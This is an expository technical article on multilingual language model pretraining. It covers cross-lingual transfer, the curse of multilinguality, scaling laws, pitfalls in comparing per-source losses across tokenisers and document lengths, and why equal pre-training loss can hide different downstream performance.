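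English is among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 target languages in the main table, followed by French (16), Spanish (13) and, surprisingly, Hebrew (11). All of Hebrew's scores are estimates, so its place on this list needs a direct test. Related languages often help each other, as with Swedish and Norwegian or Indonesian and Malay.

On average, however, the two languages in a pair interfere with each other. The mean score is −0.23 for pairs that share a script, which on the formula's scale means that a bilingual model needs about 12% more target-language text than a monolingual one. For pairs that do not share a script, the mean is −0.39, or about 20% more text. Script and language family both have statistically significant effects, but script has the larger one. Longpre and colleagues suggest that a common script helps mainly because the languages share pieces of words,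 and therefore tokens.

Transfer is also asymmetric. Across all pairs, the correlation between the score from language A to B and the score from B to A is −0.11, so the score in one direction barely predicts the score in the other. French and Spanish help each other about equally, as do Russian and Ukrainian, but the scores for Chinese and Farsi differ greatly by direction. A developer who adds a large language to support a small one therefore can't assume that the large one will benefit, and a single "compatibility" score for two languages would be misleading.

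The differences between language pairs appear early in training and mostly persist, but they change more with model size. In larger models, the scores of interfering pairs such as English to Chinese move closer to zero, while those of helpful pairs such as Spanish to Portuguese rise slightly. Limited capacity in smaller models could explain this, but so could less conflict between gradients in larger ones.

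Transfer also improves predictions of the loss for whole mixtures. Longpre and colleagues replace the number of training tokens in a standard scaling law with an effective number for the target language:

D_eff = S(D_t) + Σᵢ τᵢ S(Dᵢ) + τ_other S(D_other).

Here D_t is the number of target-language tokens, the Dᵢ are the token counts for up to three important partner languages, and D_other counts all remaining tokens. The function S gives less weight to each further pass over the same documents. The coefficient τᵢ is how much a token of partner language i helps the model learn the target language, relative to a token of the target language itself. If it were 0.1 for Spanish with Portuguese as the target, ten Spanish tokens would help the model learn Portuguese as much as one Portuguese token.

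They tested the formula on mixtures they had left out when fitting it. With only the target language's tokens, it explained 64% of the variation in loss. Adding all other languages as a single group raised this only to 66%, but giving the three partners their own exchange rates raised it to 82%. So the loss on a language depends on both which other languages are in the mixture and how much other text there is.

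A multilingual model can also serve as a starting point for training on a single language. Longpre and colleagues found that continuing to train such a model on the target language gave a lower loss at first than training from scratch. Training from scratch gave the lower loss after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Few languages have that much text. The corpus contains about 770 million distinct tokens of Swahili, so training on even 144 billion would require nearly 190 passes over them.

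### The price of adding languages

A different set of runs measures the curse itself. Longpre and colleagues trained models on mixtures of 4 to 50 languages, always with an equal share for each, and fitted the loss on a language with

L = L_∞ + A·K^φ / N^α + B·K^ψ / D_t^β,

where K is the number of languages, N is the number of parameters, and D_t is the number of tokens in the language under test. L_∞ estimates the irreducible loss. The second term is the part of the loss due to limited model size, and the third is the part due to limited data. With K = 1, the formula reduces to a standard scaling law for one language.

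The fit gives φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04. Adding languages therefore increases the size term, which is the curse, and decreases the data term, which is transfer. If the number of languages quadruples while the model and the text per language stay the same, the size term is multiplied by 4^0.11, an increase of about 16%, and the data term shrinks by about 5%.

These two exponents can reproduce the pattern that Conneau and colleagues described. Adding a language lowers the loss as long as the data term is more than 0.11/0.04 = 2.75 times the size term. Suppose that for a language trained alone the data term is four times the size term, because little text exists. The ratio falls as K^(−0.15) when other languages join, so they lower the loss until there are about 12 languages and raise it after that. For a language with plenty of text, the ratio may be below 2.75 from the start, in which case every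 added language raises the loss. These results follow from the formula, and a real language could have a different turning point.

If the total budget is fixed instead, quadrupling the number of languages leaves each with a quarter as much text as before. Longpre and colleagues give scaling factors that imply a β of about 0.15, so the loss of text alone would raise the data term by about 23%. Transfer makes up for some of this, leaving a net rise of about 16%, the same percentage as the rise in the size term. A study that fixes the total budget and reports a curse has therefore measured two effects together, and one of them, the loss of text per language, has nothing to do with capacity.

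What would it take to serve four times as many languages without a higher loss on any of them? The cheapest solution restores each term to its earlier value:

N′/N = 4^(φ/α) ≈ 1.4 and D_t′/D_t = 4^(ψ/β) ≈ 0.685.

With four times as many languages, the model needs 1.4 times as many parameters. Each language needs about 32% less text because it benefits from training alongside more languages, but the total number of tokens still rises by a factor of 4 × 0.685 = 2.74. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so it rises by a factor of 1.4 × 2.74, or about 3.84.

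That is a mild curse, and the joint model still uses slightly less compute than separate models would. Four models of the original size, each for a quarter of the languages, would together need four times the original compute, only 4% more than the joint model. The main advantage of sharing is having one model, 1.4 times the original size, instead of four.

The evidence for the law is weaker above eight languages, where there is only one mixture of each size, so the effect of the number of languages is hard to separate from the effect of the particular languages added. The 50-language mixture also gives languages with very little text, such as Bambara and Ewe, the same share as English. Training must repeat their text many times, and this version of the law doesn't account for repetition. Some of the apparent effect of K could therefore come from poor or repeated data.

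### A test with 400 languages

By contrast, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with 1.1 and 3 billion parameters and found no significant curse of multilinguality at this scale.

In the main test, each model had 3 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, 40 billion of them English. The other 60 billion came from the 25, 50, 100, 200 or 400 largest non-English languages, sampled either naturally or at a temperature of 3.3. The table gives the English loss and the number of tokens left for the 25 largest of these languages.

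| Other languages | English loss, natural | English loss, temperature | Tokens for the largest 25, natural | Tokens for the largest 25, temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.678 | 2.675 | 60 billion | 60 billion |
| 50 | 2.678 | 2.681 | 55.8 billion | 40.2 billion |
| 100 | 2.682 | 2.687 | 55.1 billion | 30.5 billion |
| 200 | 2.680 | 2.696 | 55.0 billion | 25.3 billion |
| 400 | 2.678 | 2.707 | 55.0 billion | 22.1 billion |

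Increasing the number of languages from 25 to 400 doesn't change the English loss under natural sampling, but raises it by 0.032 under temperature sampling. The amount of English text is fixed, so a shortage of it can't explain the rise.

The token counts explain much of the difference between the two columns. Under natural sampling, the 350 smallest languages together receive less than a billion tokens, or about 2.5 million each on average. Although the model trains on 400 languages, over 90% of its non-English text still comes from the largest 25. Temperature sampling gives the smallest 350 about 27 billion tokens, so it is a much stronger test of how adding languages affects a model.

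Foroutan and colleagues attribute the rise under temperature sampling to data quality, because small languages tend to have noisier text, which this method repeats more often. That may be right, but the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. The model has to store more about the small languages, which leaves less capacity for English. It also trains on less German and French text, and that text may have helped it with English.

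Some evidence that languages can help each other comes from models trained on 1,834 languages, none of them English. The loss on English text fell when the large languages had a bigger share of the mixture. English performance correlated with the share of Germanic languages (0.81) and Romance languages (0.79), but the highest correlation was with Slavic languages (0.85). The large families all gain share when the small languages lose it, so we can't tell from these correlations which family helped.

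The benchmark results are harder to explain. With 25 languages, the English losses under the two sampling methods differ by only 0.003. Yet average accuracy on English tasks is 50.1% under natural sampling and 43.2% under temperature sampling, with a stated uncertainty of about 1.9 points. If related languages caused this gap, one would expect the loss to reflect at least some of it.

A second experiment, which used 30 languages and varied the share of English, isolates the effect of data shortage more cleanly. When the total was fixed at 100 billion tokens, the average loss on the other languages stayed fairly stable until English made up about 40% of the data, and got worse from about 50%. When English was instead added to a fixed budget of about 90 billion tokens for the other languages, their average loss did not get worse even at 60% English. At that share, the model trained on 431 million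 tokens of Swahili in the first design and about a billion in the second. The harm in the first design therefore came mainly from English displacing other text, at least for the average language.

Foroutan and colleagues also tested how much language family matters when one large language supports several smaller ones. For a group of Slavic languages and a group that uses the Cyrillic script, English worked about as well as Russian until the supporting language took up half of the data. Above that, when the small languages had little text of their own, Russian was slightly better. Combining the two gave the lowest loss. These results agree with English's high rank in the transfer table, but suggest that closeness between languages matters most when data are scarce.

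Foroutan and colleagues also varied the order in which languages entered training. Some models saw only English for the first quarter, and others began with four large languages. Whenever new languages joined, the loss on the earlier ones rose for a while and then recovered. By the end, the average loss on the non-pivot languages was about the same for every order. They conclude that interference stems from limited capacity and that a better order won't remove it. The temporary rises could reflect conflicting gradients, but they could also occur because the earlier languages' share of the training data shrank when new ones joined.

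### Why the verdicts differ

The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. When all languages get equal shares, each new language takes as much of the mixture as any other, whereas under natural sampling the 400th language takes almost nothing. The temperature-sampling results lie between these extremes and show a small rise in loss, which is the direction the fitted law predicts for a model short of capacity. Foroutan and colleagues themselves attribute the curse partly to finite capacity and partly to mixtures that give too much weight to poor data.

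They also average over languages, which makes it hard to tell whether results for a small language got worse. Except for English, the results for this experiment are weighted averages over the largest 25, 50, 100 or 200 languages. When the number of training languages increases from 25 to 400, these averages stay stable under natural sampling and rise by up to about 0.1 under temperature sampling. The rise is smaller if the languages already in the mixture keep the same number of tokens when other languages are added, so part of it comes from those languages having less data.

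If the weights follow the training tokens, the languages ranked 51 to 200 make up about 1.4% of the average for the largest 200 in the 400-language model with natural sampling. If the loss on all 150 of them rose by 1.0, the average would rise by only 0.014. The appendix doesn't show whether their losses rose, since it plots losses for individual languages only in the experiment with English and Russian as supporting languages. The stable average is good evidence that a long tail of tiny languages does not harm the large ones. Like a low averaged loss, it is weak evidence about the tail, because the small languages contribute so little to the average.

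Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure*, point out that earlier studies differed in whether they fixed the total amount of training or let it grow with the number of languages, whether they sampled languages evenly or according to real-world volumes, and whether they reported results for all training languages or for a fixed group.

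The choice of languages to report can make a model appear to suffer from the curse of multilinguality when it doesn't. If a model has a loss of 2.5 on each of ten languages, and a new model adds ten harder languages with a loss of 3.5 on each, the average over all training languages rises from 2.5 to 3.0 even if the loss on the original ten doesn't change.

To test how much these choices matter, Bafna and colleagues tried all eight combinations with small four-layer text models and up to 100 languages, training each model five times. They measured representation quality directly, for example by checking whether a sentence lay closer to its translation than to other sentences in the translation's language. In four of the combinations, every measure got worse as the number of languages grew. In the other four, at least one measure stayed stable or improved, and these were generally the combinations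 in which the evaluated languages kept many tokens. The same architecture can appear cursed or not depending on the design, and at this small scale the amount of text accounted for much of the difference.

### How much room languages need

Bafna and colleagues also ask whether a curse is unavoidable in principle. A model represents a word or sentence as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. The researchers call such a space perfectly multilingual if it meets two conditions. Within each language, concepts must have the same order of similarity as in a good reference space, so that "dog" is closer to "cat" than to "bark" in German as well as in English. Each concept must also be closer to its translations than to any other concept in any language. In addition, all points must stay a minimum distance apart, because otherwise a model could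 meet both conditions by putting all translations of a concept at the same point.

Their theorem is that the number of dimensions needed for L languages grows only in proportion to log L. The proof builds such a space by attaching a language marker to each concept. If z_c is the reference point for concept c, and u_ℓ is the marker for language ℓ, both of length 1, the representation is

x_{c,ℓ} = (z_c, u_ℓ) / √2.

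The cosine similarity of two such points is the average of the similarity of their concepts and the similarity of their markers. Words in one language share the same marker, so it adds the same amount to every comparison within that language and doesn't change how the similarities rank. Translations have identical concepts but different markers. If two different concepts never have a similarity above γ, translations are always closest to each other as long as the similarity of any two markers is greater than γ.

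The markers must therefore be similar, but not so similar that they merge. The number of points that fit on a sphere under these limits grows exponentially with its dimension, so the dimension needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of languages, L. No construction can improve on this logarithmic growth, because the L translations of a single concept already have to stay apart.

For a practical case, Bafna and colleagues require every pair of markers to have a similarity between 0.9 and 0.99. They place 7,000 markers, about one for each of the world's languages, at random in 30 dimensions and calculate that the probability that at least one pair falls outside this range is at most 0.82. Because this is below 1, some arrangement must keep every pair within the range. By comparison, Foroutan and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter models represent each token in 2,496 dimensions.

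The theorem rules out one explanation of the curse, that representations run out of room, but a model could still run short of parameters. It must learn which Yoruba word belongs at which point and store this knowledge in its parameters, and the theorem does not limit how many that takes. The proof also assumes that all languages express the same concepts with the same relations between them. Bafna and colleagues acknowledge that language-specific concepts would require additional dimensions. Finally, even if a good arrangement exists, training may not find it.

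*Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (Kesen, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) shows how far training can fall short. Pixel language models read text as images of the written words and have no vocabulary. The study compared a model trained on English, Hindi, Chinese and Ukrainian with models trained on eight and sixteen languages, including the original four. Each model had 86 million parameters. Every language had the same amount of text and the same number of passes over it in each model, so a shortage of data could not affect the comparison.

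The sixteen-language model did worse than the four-language model on the shared languages in all five benchmarks. In its final layer, the representations of sentences with the same meaning in different languages were also less closely aligned. The model has 768 dimensions, and by the theorem, representing twelve more languages requires very few extra dimensions, so a shortage of dimensions is unlikely to be the reason.

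Kesen and colleagues then trained a model with 307 million parameters on the same sixteen languages. On average over the shared languages, it did better than the small four-language model on every benchmark. The scores for sorting sentences by topic show how this average breaks down:

| Language | 86M parameters, 4 languages | 86M parameters, 16 languages | 307M parameters, 16 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
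| English | 86.2 | 81.6 | 86.8 |
| Hindi | 84.0 | 79.5 | 83.1 |
| Chinese | 82.9 | 81.8 | 82.1 |
| Ukrainian | 83.8 | 80.8 | 86.8 |
| Average | 84.2 | 80.9 | 84.7 |

English and Ukrainian end up above their starting points, while Hindi and Chinese remain slightly below theirs. The shortfalls are within the variation between fine-tuning runs, so they may be due to chance.

The two eight-language models offer a limited test of the role of script. One added four languages in the Latin script, and the other added four in new scripts. Results on the original four languages worsened about equally in both. These models don't use tokens, so this result is expected if a common script helps through shared tokens. But only English among the original languages uses the Latin script, so the other three had little to gain from either set of additions.

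Kesen and colleagues conclude that more capacity mitigates the curse, which agrees with the weaker interference that Longpre and colleagues found in larger models. But Kesen and colleagues pre-trained each model only once and did not train a 307-million-parameter model on just the original four languages. If such a model scored higher still, as it might, the twelve added languages would still be doing harm at the larger size, and the general benefit of more parameters would be hiding it.

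## Comparing losses across sources

Reporting a separate loss for each source prevents the average from hiding small sources, but the source with the highest loss isn't necessarily the one the model handles worst. In *xLSTM*, Pöppel, Prudnikova and colleagues (2024) trained a Llama model with 1.4 billion parameters and measured its perplexity (the exponentiated loss) on hundreds of kinds of English text and code. It was 2.30 on program code and 23.04 on Reddit posts, which correspond to losses of 0.83 and 3.14 nats per token. Conversation is harder to predict than code for almost any model, so the higher loss on Reddit posts doesn't mean that this model handles them poorly.

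### Predictability, length and leaked text

Suppose the irreducible loss is 0.50 on code and 3.00 on Reddit posts. The excess loss is then 0.33 on code and 0.14 on Reddit posts, so the model has more left to learn about code, even though its loss on code is lower. In practice, nobody knows the irreducible losses.

Document length also affects the loss, because a model has almost no context at the start of a document. Suppose a model has a loss of 4.0 on the first 50 tokens of each document and 2.5 on later tokens, and this holds for two sources. If one source consists of 50-token posts and the other of 1,000-token threads, their average losses are 4.0 and about 2.58, although the model predicts both equally well at any position they share.

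The same Llama model had a perplexity of 34.84 on posts from the social network Gab and 9.67 on threads from the message board 4chan. Both sets of text come from Paloma, a benchmark that Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Language Model Fit*, introduced. They treat each Gab post as a document of its own but join 4chan posts into long threads, and they attribute such gaps mainly to document length. Comparing only tokens at the same position would remove this effect, but it would also exclude the shortest documents from most of the comparison. (The CTC loss, common in speech recognition, has a similar problem because it adds up over a whole recording.)

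Contamination means that some of the held-out text also occurs in the training data. Suppose a model's loss on new text is 3.0 for source A and 2.8 for source B. If a tenth of A's held-out text was also in the training data, and the model's loss on that tenth is only 0.2, the measured loss for A is 0.9 × 3.0 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 2.72, so the model appears to predict A better than B.

One way to reduce the risk is to test on text published after the training data was collected, as *PLLuM* (2025) does for a family of Polish models. But new articles can still quote old ones and may be harder to predict simply because they cover recent events.

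### Tokens, bytes and meanings

Per-token losses are especially misleading across languages, because a tokeniser may need many more tokens for the same content in one language than in another. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, reports that the tokenisers of Mistral and NVIDIA use about 13 times as many tokens for Khmer as for similar English text. With Google's tokeniser, the ratio is at most 3.4 for any script.

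Suppose an English sentence has 20 tokens and a total loss of 60 nats, or 3.0 per token, and its Khmer translation has 260 tokens and a total loss of 260 nats, or 1.0 per token. The loss per token in Khmer is a third of that in English, but the loss for the same content is more than four times as high. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) found that training tokenisers on parallel text, meaning translations of the same material, did not meaningfully reduce differences in token counts between languages.

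The usual correction is to divide by bytes instead of tokens:

bits per byte = total loss in nats / (number of bytes × ln 2).

Dividing by bytes gives models with different tokenisers the same denominator on the same text, but the denominator still varies between languages, because a Khmer character typically takes three bytes and a Latin letter one. Suppose that the English sentence has 80 bytes and its Khmer translation 240, and that a better model has total losses of 60 and 120 nats on them. It scores 1.08 bits per byte in English and 0.72 in Khmer, so it again appears to model Khmer better, even though its total loss for the same content is twice as high in Khmer.

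*Apples to Apples?* (2026) tested how much such units distort real comparisons. It used 50 small models, each trained on one of ten languages with one of five vocabulary sizes. The training text was parallel, so every language had the same content. Bits per byte correlated at −0.94 with the number of bytes a language needed, and per-token loss correlated at −0.93 with the number of tokens. Chinese, which needs few bytes and characters, consistently came last when the loss was divided by either.

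The study recommends comparing the total loss on parallel sentences, without dividing it by length. This total had no significant correlation with the number of bytes, characters or tokens. But with only ten languages, a correlation weaker than about 0.65 would not be significant, so some bias could remain. The method also needs translations, so it can't be used to compare code with chat or to test whether a model has learned material that only one source contains.

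The unit used to measure loss can change the apparent cause of a gap between sources, as well as their ranking. According to *Fewer Words, Not Fewer Tokens* (2026), Arnett and Bergen (2025) found that most of the gap for languages with complex word forms came from the amount of training data, once they corrected for differences in bytes.

Longpre and colleagues use another correction in their multilingual experiments, the vocabulary-insensitive loss. *Scaling Laws with Vocabulary* (2024) defines it for a text of T tokens as

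L_u = −(1/T) Σᵢ log [p(wᵢ | preceding tokens) / p(wᵢ)],

where p(wᵢ) is simply how often token wᵢ occurs in the corpus. It measures how much better the model predicts than a baseline that knows only token frequencies. A larger vocabulary makes each token harder to guess for both the model and the baseline, so subtracting the baseline's loss should remove much of the effect.

*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that neither correction is independent of the tokeniser. The test uses untrained models that give every token the same probability. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, such a model needs 16 bits per token. If the tokens average four bytes in one language and two in another, it scores 4 bits per byte in the first language and 8 in the second, although it has learned neither. In principle, a perfect model's bits per byte would not depend on the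 tokeniser, so this difference should matter less as models improve. The test can't measure how much of it remains after training.

The vocabulary-insensitive loss has a different bias. It subtracts the baseline's bits per byte from the model's, then multiplies the difference by the average number of bytes per token. A model that saves 1 bit per byte over the baseline in both example languages scores −4 where tokens average four bytes and −2 where they average two. An earlier correlation of 0.989 between this loss and bits per byte fell to 0.057 when Schaeffer and Koyejo removed a confounding factor.

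They also prove that no measure can meet three conditions at once: only the true distribution gets the best score, identical predictions get identical scores, and all untrained models tie. Bits per byte doesn't make all untrained models tie, and the vocabulary-insensitive loss can give identical predictions different scores. This limit matters less for Longpre and colleagues' transfer scores, which compare two models on one language.

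### Comparing with a second model

If two models use the same tokeniser and are tested on the same text, the irreducible loss cancels out:

L(model 1) − L(model 2) = e(model 1) − e(model 2).

The difference in loss therefore equals the difference in excess loss, and neither the tokeniser nor document length gives one model an advantage through the unit of measurement. Contamination can still distort the result if only one model has seen the test text.

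*Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026) compares a general model trained on 720 billion tokens with specialised models that had 340 billion tokens of general training before continuing on a cluster of similar documents. The last column below gives the difference in loss, converted from the difference in perplexity.

| Source | Perplexity, general model | Perplexity, specialised model | Gap in loss (nats per token) |
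|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | 11.01 | 9.92 | 0.104 |
| Mathematics exercises | 8.14 | 7.81 | 0.041 |
| Biomedical papers | 7.90 | 7.25 | 0.086 |
| Court opinions | 5.76 | 4.85 | 0.172 |
| GitHub code | 3.74 | 3.42 | 0.089 |

Of the sources in the table, court opinions have the second-lowest perplexity but the largest gap, so the general model could improve most on them. Mathematics exercises have the second-highest perplexity and the smallest gap, perhaps because the general model already predicts them well or because none of the clusters contained much similar text. The gap is a lower bound on the improvement possible with better training, because a better specialised model would widen it.

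A cleaner reference would be a model trained on the source alone. Longpre and colleagues measured the curse of multilinguality this way, keeping model size and the number of training tokens the same. The comparison requires an extra training run for every source, and the reference is weak when the source has little data. Their Hindi and Swahili models, for instance, gained less and less from repeating the same text.

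Suppose a multilingual model has a loss of 3.2 on Swahili, and a Swahili-only model has a loss of 3.3 but would have reached 2.7 with more Swahili text. The multilingual model's lower loss then mainly reflects how little Swahili text was available, so it isn't good evidence that the model handles Swahili well.

Using one general reference model for all sources takes the least compute, but the model may be far worse on some sources than on others. Magnusson and colleagues trained a model on C4, a filtered web corpus, and its perplexity on one set of arXiv papers was 391,171, a loss of 12.9 nats per token. Assigning equal probability to each of its roughly 50,000 tokens would have given a lower loss, 10.8. The same model's perplexity on a different collection of academic papers was 14.

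Suppose a new model has a perplexity of 20 (a loss of 3.00) on both collections. Its excess loss over the C4 model is −9.88 on the arXiv papers and +0.36 on the other collection. By this measure, it appears to have learned arXiv well and to need more training on the other papers, although its loss is the same on both. DoReMi uses excess loss over a reference model to choose mixture weights, so a failure like this could also affect how the next model is trained.

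### How Paloma measures each source

Paloma controls many of these problems by testing every model on the same texts under the same rules. Magnusson and colleagues started with 16 existing datasets and used their metadata to divide them into 546 sources, which they call domains. These include 167 academic fields, 100 subreddits, 100 programming languages, 99 websites and 49 Wikipedia categories. The rest include general web corpora, forums known for hate speech, and two sets of tweets that a statistical model classified as African American or White-aligned English.

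Some of these domains overlap. Academic papers, for example, appear in several datasets and are processed differently in each. A high loss on the papers in one dataset may therefore come from their formatting rather than their subject matter.

To prevent contamination, Magnusson and colleagues removed every training document that shared a whole paragraph with the test data. They ignored paragraphs of fewer than 13 words, which often match by chance. The rule removed between 0.002% and 2.753% of the documents, depending on the corpus. It finds only exact copies, so it would miss a lightly edited paragraph. They did not apply the rule to code, where short lines recur constantly, so low losses on code may partly reflect memorised text.

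They sampled about 100,000 tokens from each domain for validation and as many for testing, with a few exceptions. Sampling in proportion to size would have left small domains with too little text to measure loss reliably. To choose the sample size, they measured how much perplexity varied between 20 random samples of C4 and assumed that other domains behave similarly. This assumption is less certain for books, where 100,000 tokens may come from only a few dozen documents.

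All their own models use one vocabulary, and they recommend bits per byte only when vocabularies have to differ. They also fix the order of the training data and evaluate each document separately instead of packing several into one input. On an early version of a 1.4-billion-parameter model, perplexity on web text was 42.6 when documents were evaluated separately, with a spread of 0.3 between samples, and 92.2 when they were packed together, with a spread of 17.3. Two laboratories could therefore report very different losses for the same model and source if only one of them packed documents.

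### Six training corpora compared

Magnusson and colleagues used these rules to train six one-billion-parameter models, each on about 150 billion tokens from a different corpus. The architecture and training settings were almost the same for all six. Three of the corpora (C4, the English part of mC4, and RefinedWeb) contain only web pages from Common Crawl. The other three (The Pile, RedPajama and Dolma) add sources such as books, code and academic papers.

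The models trained only on Common Crawl did much worse on some domains, and more training did not always help. Between about 20 and 150 billion tokens, the loss rose on 65 domains for the C4 model and on 43 for the mC4 model. The other four models had six such cases in total. The RefinedWeb model improved more consistently, but its perplexity still reached 21,652 on code in Max, a programming language for music.

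Magnusson and colleagues suggest that the web corpora's filters had removed some kinds of text entirely. The C4 filters, for example, are meant to keep only natural language, and the arXiv papers on which the C4 model failed contain a lot of LaTeX markup. A source left out of training has a weight of zero in the averaged loss, so that loss can be low however badly the model predicts the source.

The study included only one training run per corpus, so some of the jumps could come from instability rather than missing data. The RedPajama model got worse on many domains at its last checkpoint, shortly after a brief spike in its training loss. The models date from 2023 and are small by current standards, so the size of their failures is a poor guide to today's models.

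The method of averaging across domains also matters. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 391,171 on one of RedPajama's seven domains and 10 on each of the other six. The average of the seven perplexities is about 55,900, but averaging the losses and then exponentiating gives about 45. The larger figure makes the failure obvious but doesn't show how well the model does on the other six domains. A model that is mediocre on all seven could also produce the smaller figure.

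### A few tokens make up half of the loss

Even the average loss on a single source can depend heavily on a small set of common tokens. Magnusson and colleagues added up a 7-billion-parameter model's loss for each vocabulary entry and found that 5% of the entries accounted for roughly half of the total. Common tokens are easier to predict on average, but they occur so often that they can still contribute more to the total loss. A token that occurs 1,000 times with a loss of 1.0 contributes 1,000 nats, while one that occurs ten times with a loss of 8.0 contributes 80.

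A model can lower its loss on a source mainly by predicting common words better, without learning the source's specialised terms. In one comparison of two models, the larger had a lower loss on every domain, yet the smaller was better on 8.5% of vocabulary entries in text from popular websites and on 32.1% in tweets. The smaller model's advantage was most common among rare tokens, which hardly affect a source's overall loss.

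### Rankings that change with the source

Later studies still use Paloma, but often in less detail. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) and *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) both use seven general datasets and leave out the separate collections of subreddits, academic fields and dialects. *Investigating ReLoRA* (2025) uses a subsample of only 1,440 data points.

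*Learning Dynamics of Meta-Learning in Small Model Pretraining* (2025) reports a single perplexity for the Paloma benchmark. After 6,000 steps, one of its meta-learning models had a lower training loss than the ordinary version (3.67 against 4.14) but a higher perplexity on Paloma (113.76 against 80.25). The lower training loss did not carry over to other text, but the single perplexity doesn't show which sources the model predicted worse. None of these four studies repeats the comparison of training corpora, so they can't show whether more recent web corpora cause the same failures.

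Pöppel and colleagues made fuller use of the benchmark, with results for 571 domains from an earlier version. They trained their Llama model and a model with the Mamba architecture on the same 300 billion tokens with the same tokeniser, so differences between the two on any one source are easy to interpret. Some of the perplexities were:

| Text | Llama | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| Program code | 2.30 | 2.33 |
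| Google Patents | 7.59 | 7.84 |
| 4chan | 9.67 | 9.80 |
| BBC website | 9.35 | 8.91 |
| New York Times website | 13.13 | 12.66 |
| NME music website | 14.12 | 13.28 |
| Reddit | 23.04 | 21.97 |

Mamba has the lower average over the benchmark's 12 main groups of text (11.84 against 12.04) and does better on most C4 websites. A developer who looked only at the average would choose Mamba, even for a product that works mainly with code or patents.

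The difference on 4chan is only about 0.013 nats per token, and another training run might reverse it. But Llama had a lower loss on all four parts of the 4chan test set, and also in the versions with about 400 and 800 million parameters. Llama can refer back to any earlier token in its context, while Mamba keeps a fixed-size summary. This may help Llama on text that repeats itself, such as code, patents and threads in which every post has a similar header.

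The table shows which of the two models predicts each source better, but not whether either predicts it well, since two models trained on the same data may both predict the same sources poorly.

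## Equal pre-training loss, different downstream performance

Measuring the loss on each source separately can show that a model predicts a source poorly, even when the averaged loss hides it. But even the loss on a single source may not reflect how useful the model's parameters are. Two models can have the same loss on every source and still differ in downstream performance, meaning how well they do on the tasks people later use or fine-tune them for. More detailed loss reports can't reveal this difference.

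### Good predictions from poor features

In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) used artificial languages to demonstrate the problem. They generated the text themselves, so they knew the true probability of every masked token and therefore the irreducible loss, which was 3.196 for one of the languages. They trained one model normally and another, with the same architecture, with an extra objective meant to worsen its downstream performance without raising its pre-training loss. They also used the true probabilities themselves as features, like a lookup table. They then tested how well a linear classifier could identify hidden grammatical categories from each set of features.

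| Features | Pre-training loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training with the harmful objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| True probabilities (lookup table) | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table has the lowest possible loss but the worst features. Predicting a missing word well only requires outputting the right probabilities, and many different internal features can produce the same output. The test sentences came from the same distribution as the pre-training text, so unfamiliar data can't explain the differences in downstream performance.

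Ordinary training produced such differences too. With almost the same loss, larger models outperformed smaller ones by 2.0% to 6.9%, depending on the dataset. Accuracy also kept rising when training continued after the loss had stopped improving. However, these effects were strongest close to the irreducible loss, and Liu and colleagues could not train models that far on real text.

*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) gives an example from a more realistic model, the one-billion-parameter OLMo-2. Weight decay is a setting that shrinks the parameters slightly at every training step. A weight decay of 0.1 gave the lowest pre-training loss, 2.609. Weight decays of 0.3 and 1.0 gave losses of 2.621 and 2.706, but those two models did noticeably better on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. Lower pre-training loss still tended to go with better results overall.

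### Distant and close minima

Chen and colleagues propose a geometric explanation based on the individual sources. Each source has its own minimum, a parameter setting at which the loss on that source is lowest. Training ends near a minimum of the averaged loss, and this point may be close to the sources' own minima or far from them.

Suppose that a model has a single parameter θ, and that each of two equally weighted sources has the loss

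L(θ) = 0.5(θ − m)² + c,

where m is the position of the source's minimum and c is the loss there. The averaged loss is lowest at θ = 0 in both of the following cases:

| | Distant minima | Close minima |
|---|---|---|
| Positions of the minima, m | −1 and 1 | −0.1 and 0.1 |
| Loss at each minimum, c | 0 | 0.495 |
| Loss on each source at θ = 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Loss at θ = 0 on a new task whose minimum is twice as far away | 2.0 | 0.515 |

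The averaged loss and both per-source losses are the same, but the model with close minima does much better on the new task.

Chen and colleagues formalize this picture in a theorem about K training sources and an unseen task. They assume that every loss is a parabola (in many dimensions, a bowl) with the same curvature a and lowest value c. They also assume that the positions of all the minima, including the unseen task's, are drawn independently from one distribution. Let σ² be the expected squared distance of a minimum from the centre of that distribution.

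Training finds the average of the K minima. The expected training loss is then c + (a/2)(1 − 1/K)σ², and the expected loss on the unseen task is c + (a/2)(1 + 1/K)σ². Subtracting one from the other gives

expected loss on an unseen task = training loss + aσ²/K.

If two models have the same training loss, the one whose minima are closer together therefore has the lower expected loss on an unseen task. In the example, a = 1 and K = 2. The usual estimate of σ² from two points is 2 for the distant minima and 0.02 for the close ones, so the expected losses are 1.5 and 0.51, respectively.

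The advantage shrinks quickly as the number of sources grows. By the same formulas, the extra loss on an unseen task is 2/(K − 1) times the amount by which the training loss exceeds c. This factor falls from 2 with two sources to 0.04 with 51. The theorem therefore predicts a small effect for a realistic pre-training corpus, which typically has more than 50 sources according to Chen and colleagues.

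The assumptions are also strong. Real sources differ in their irreducible loss, and a set of school mathematics problems is hardly a random draw from the same distribution as the training sources. A more general version of the theorem allows the curvature to vary but gives only an upper bound. In the proved version, if the largest curvature is ten times the smallest, the bound is more than 1,000 times what the simple formula gives for the largest curvature. A bound this loose can't show that the model with closer minima will do better.

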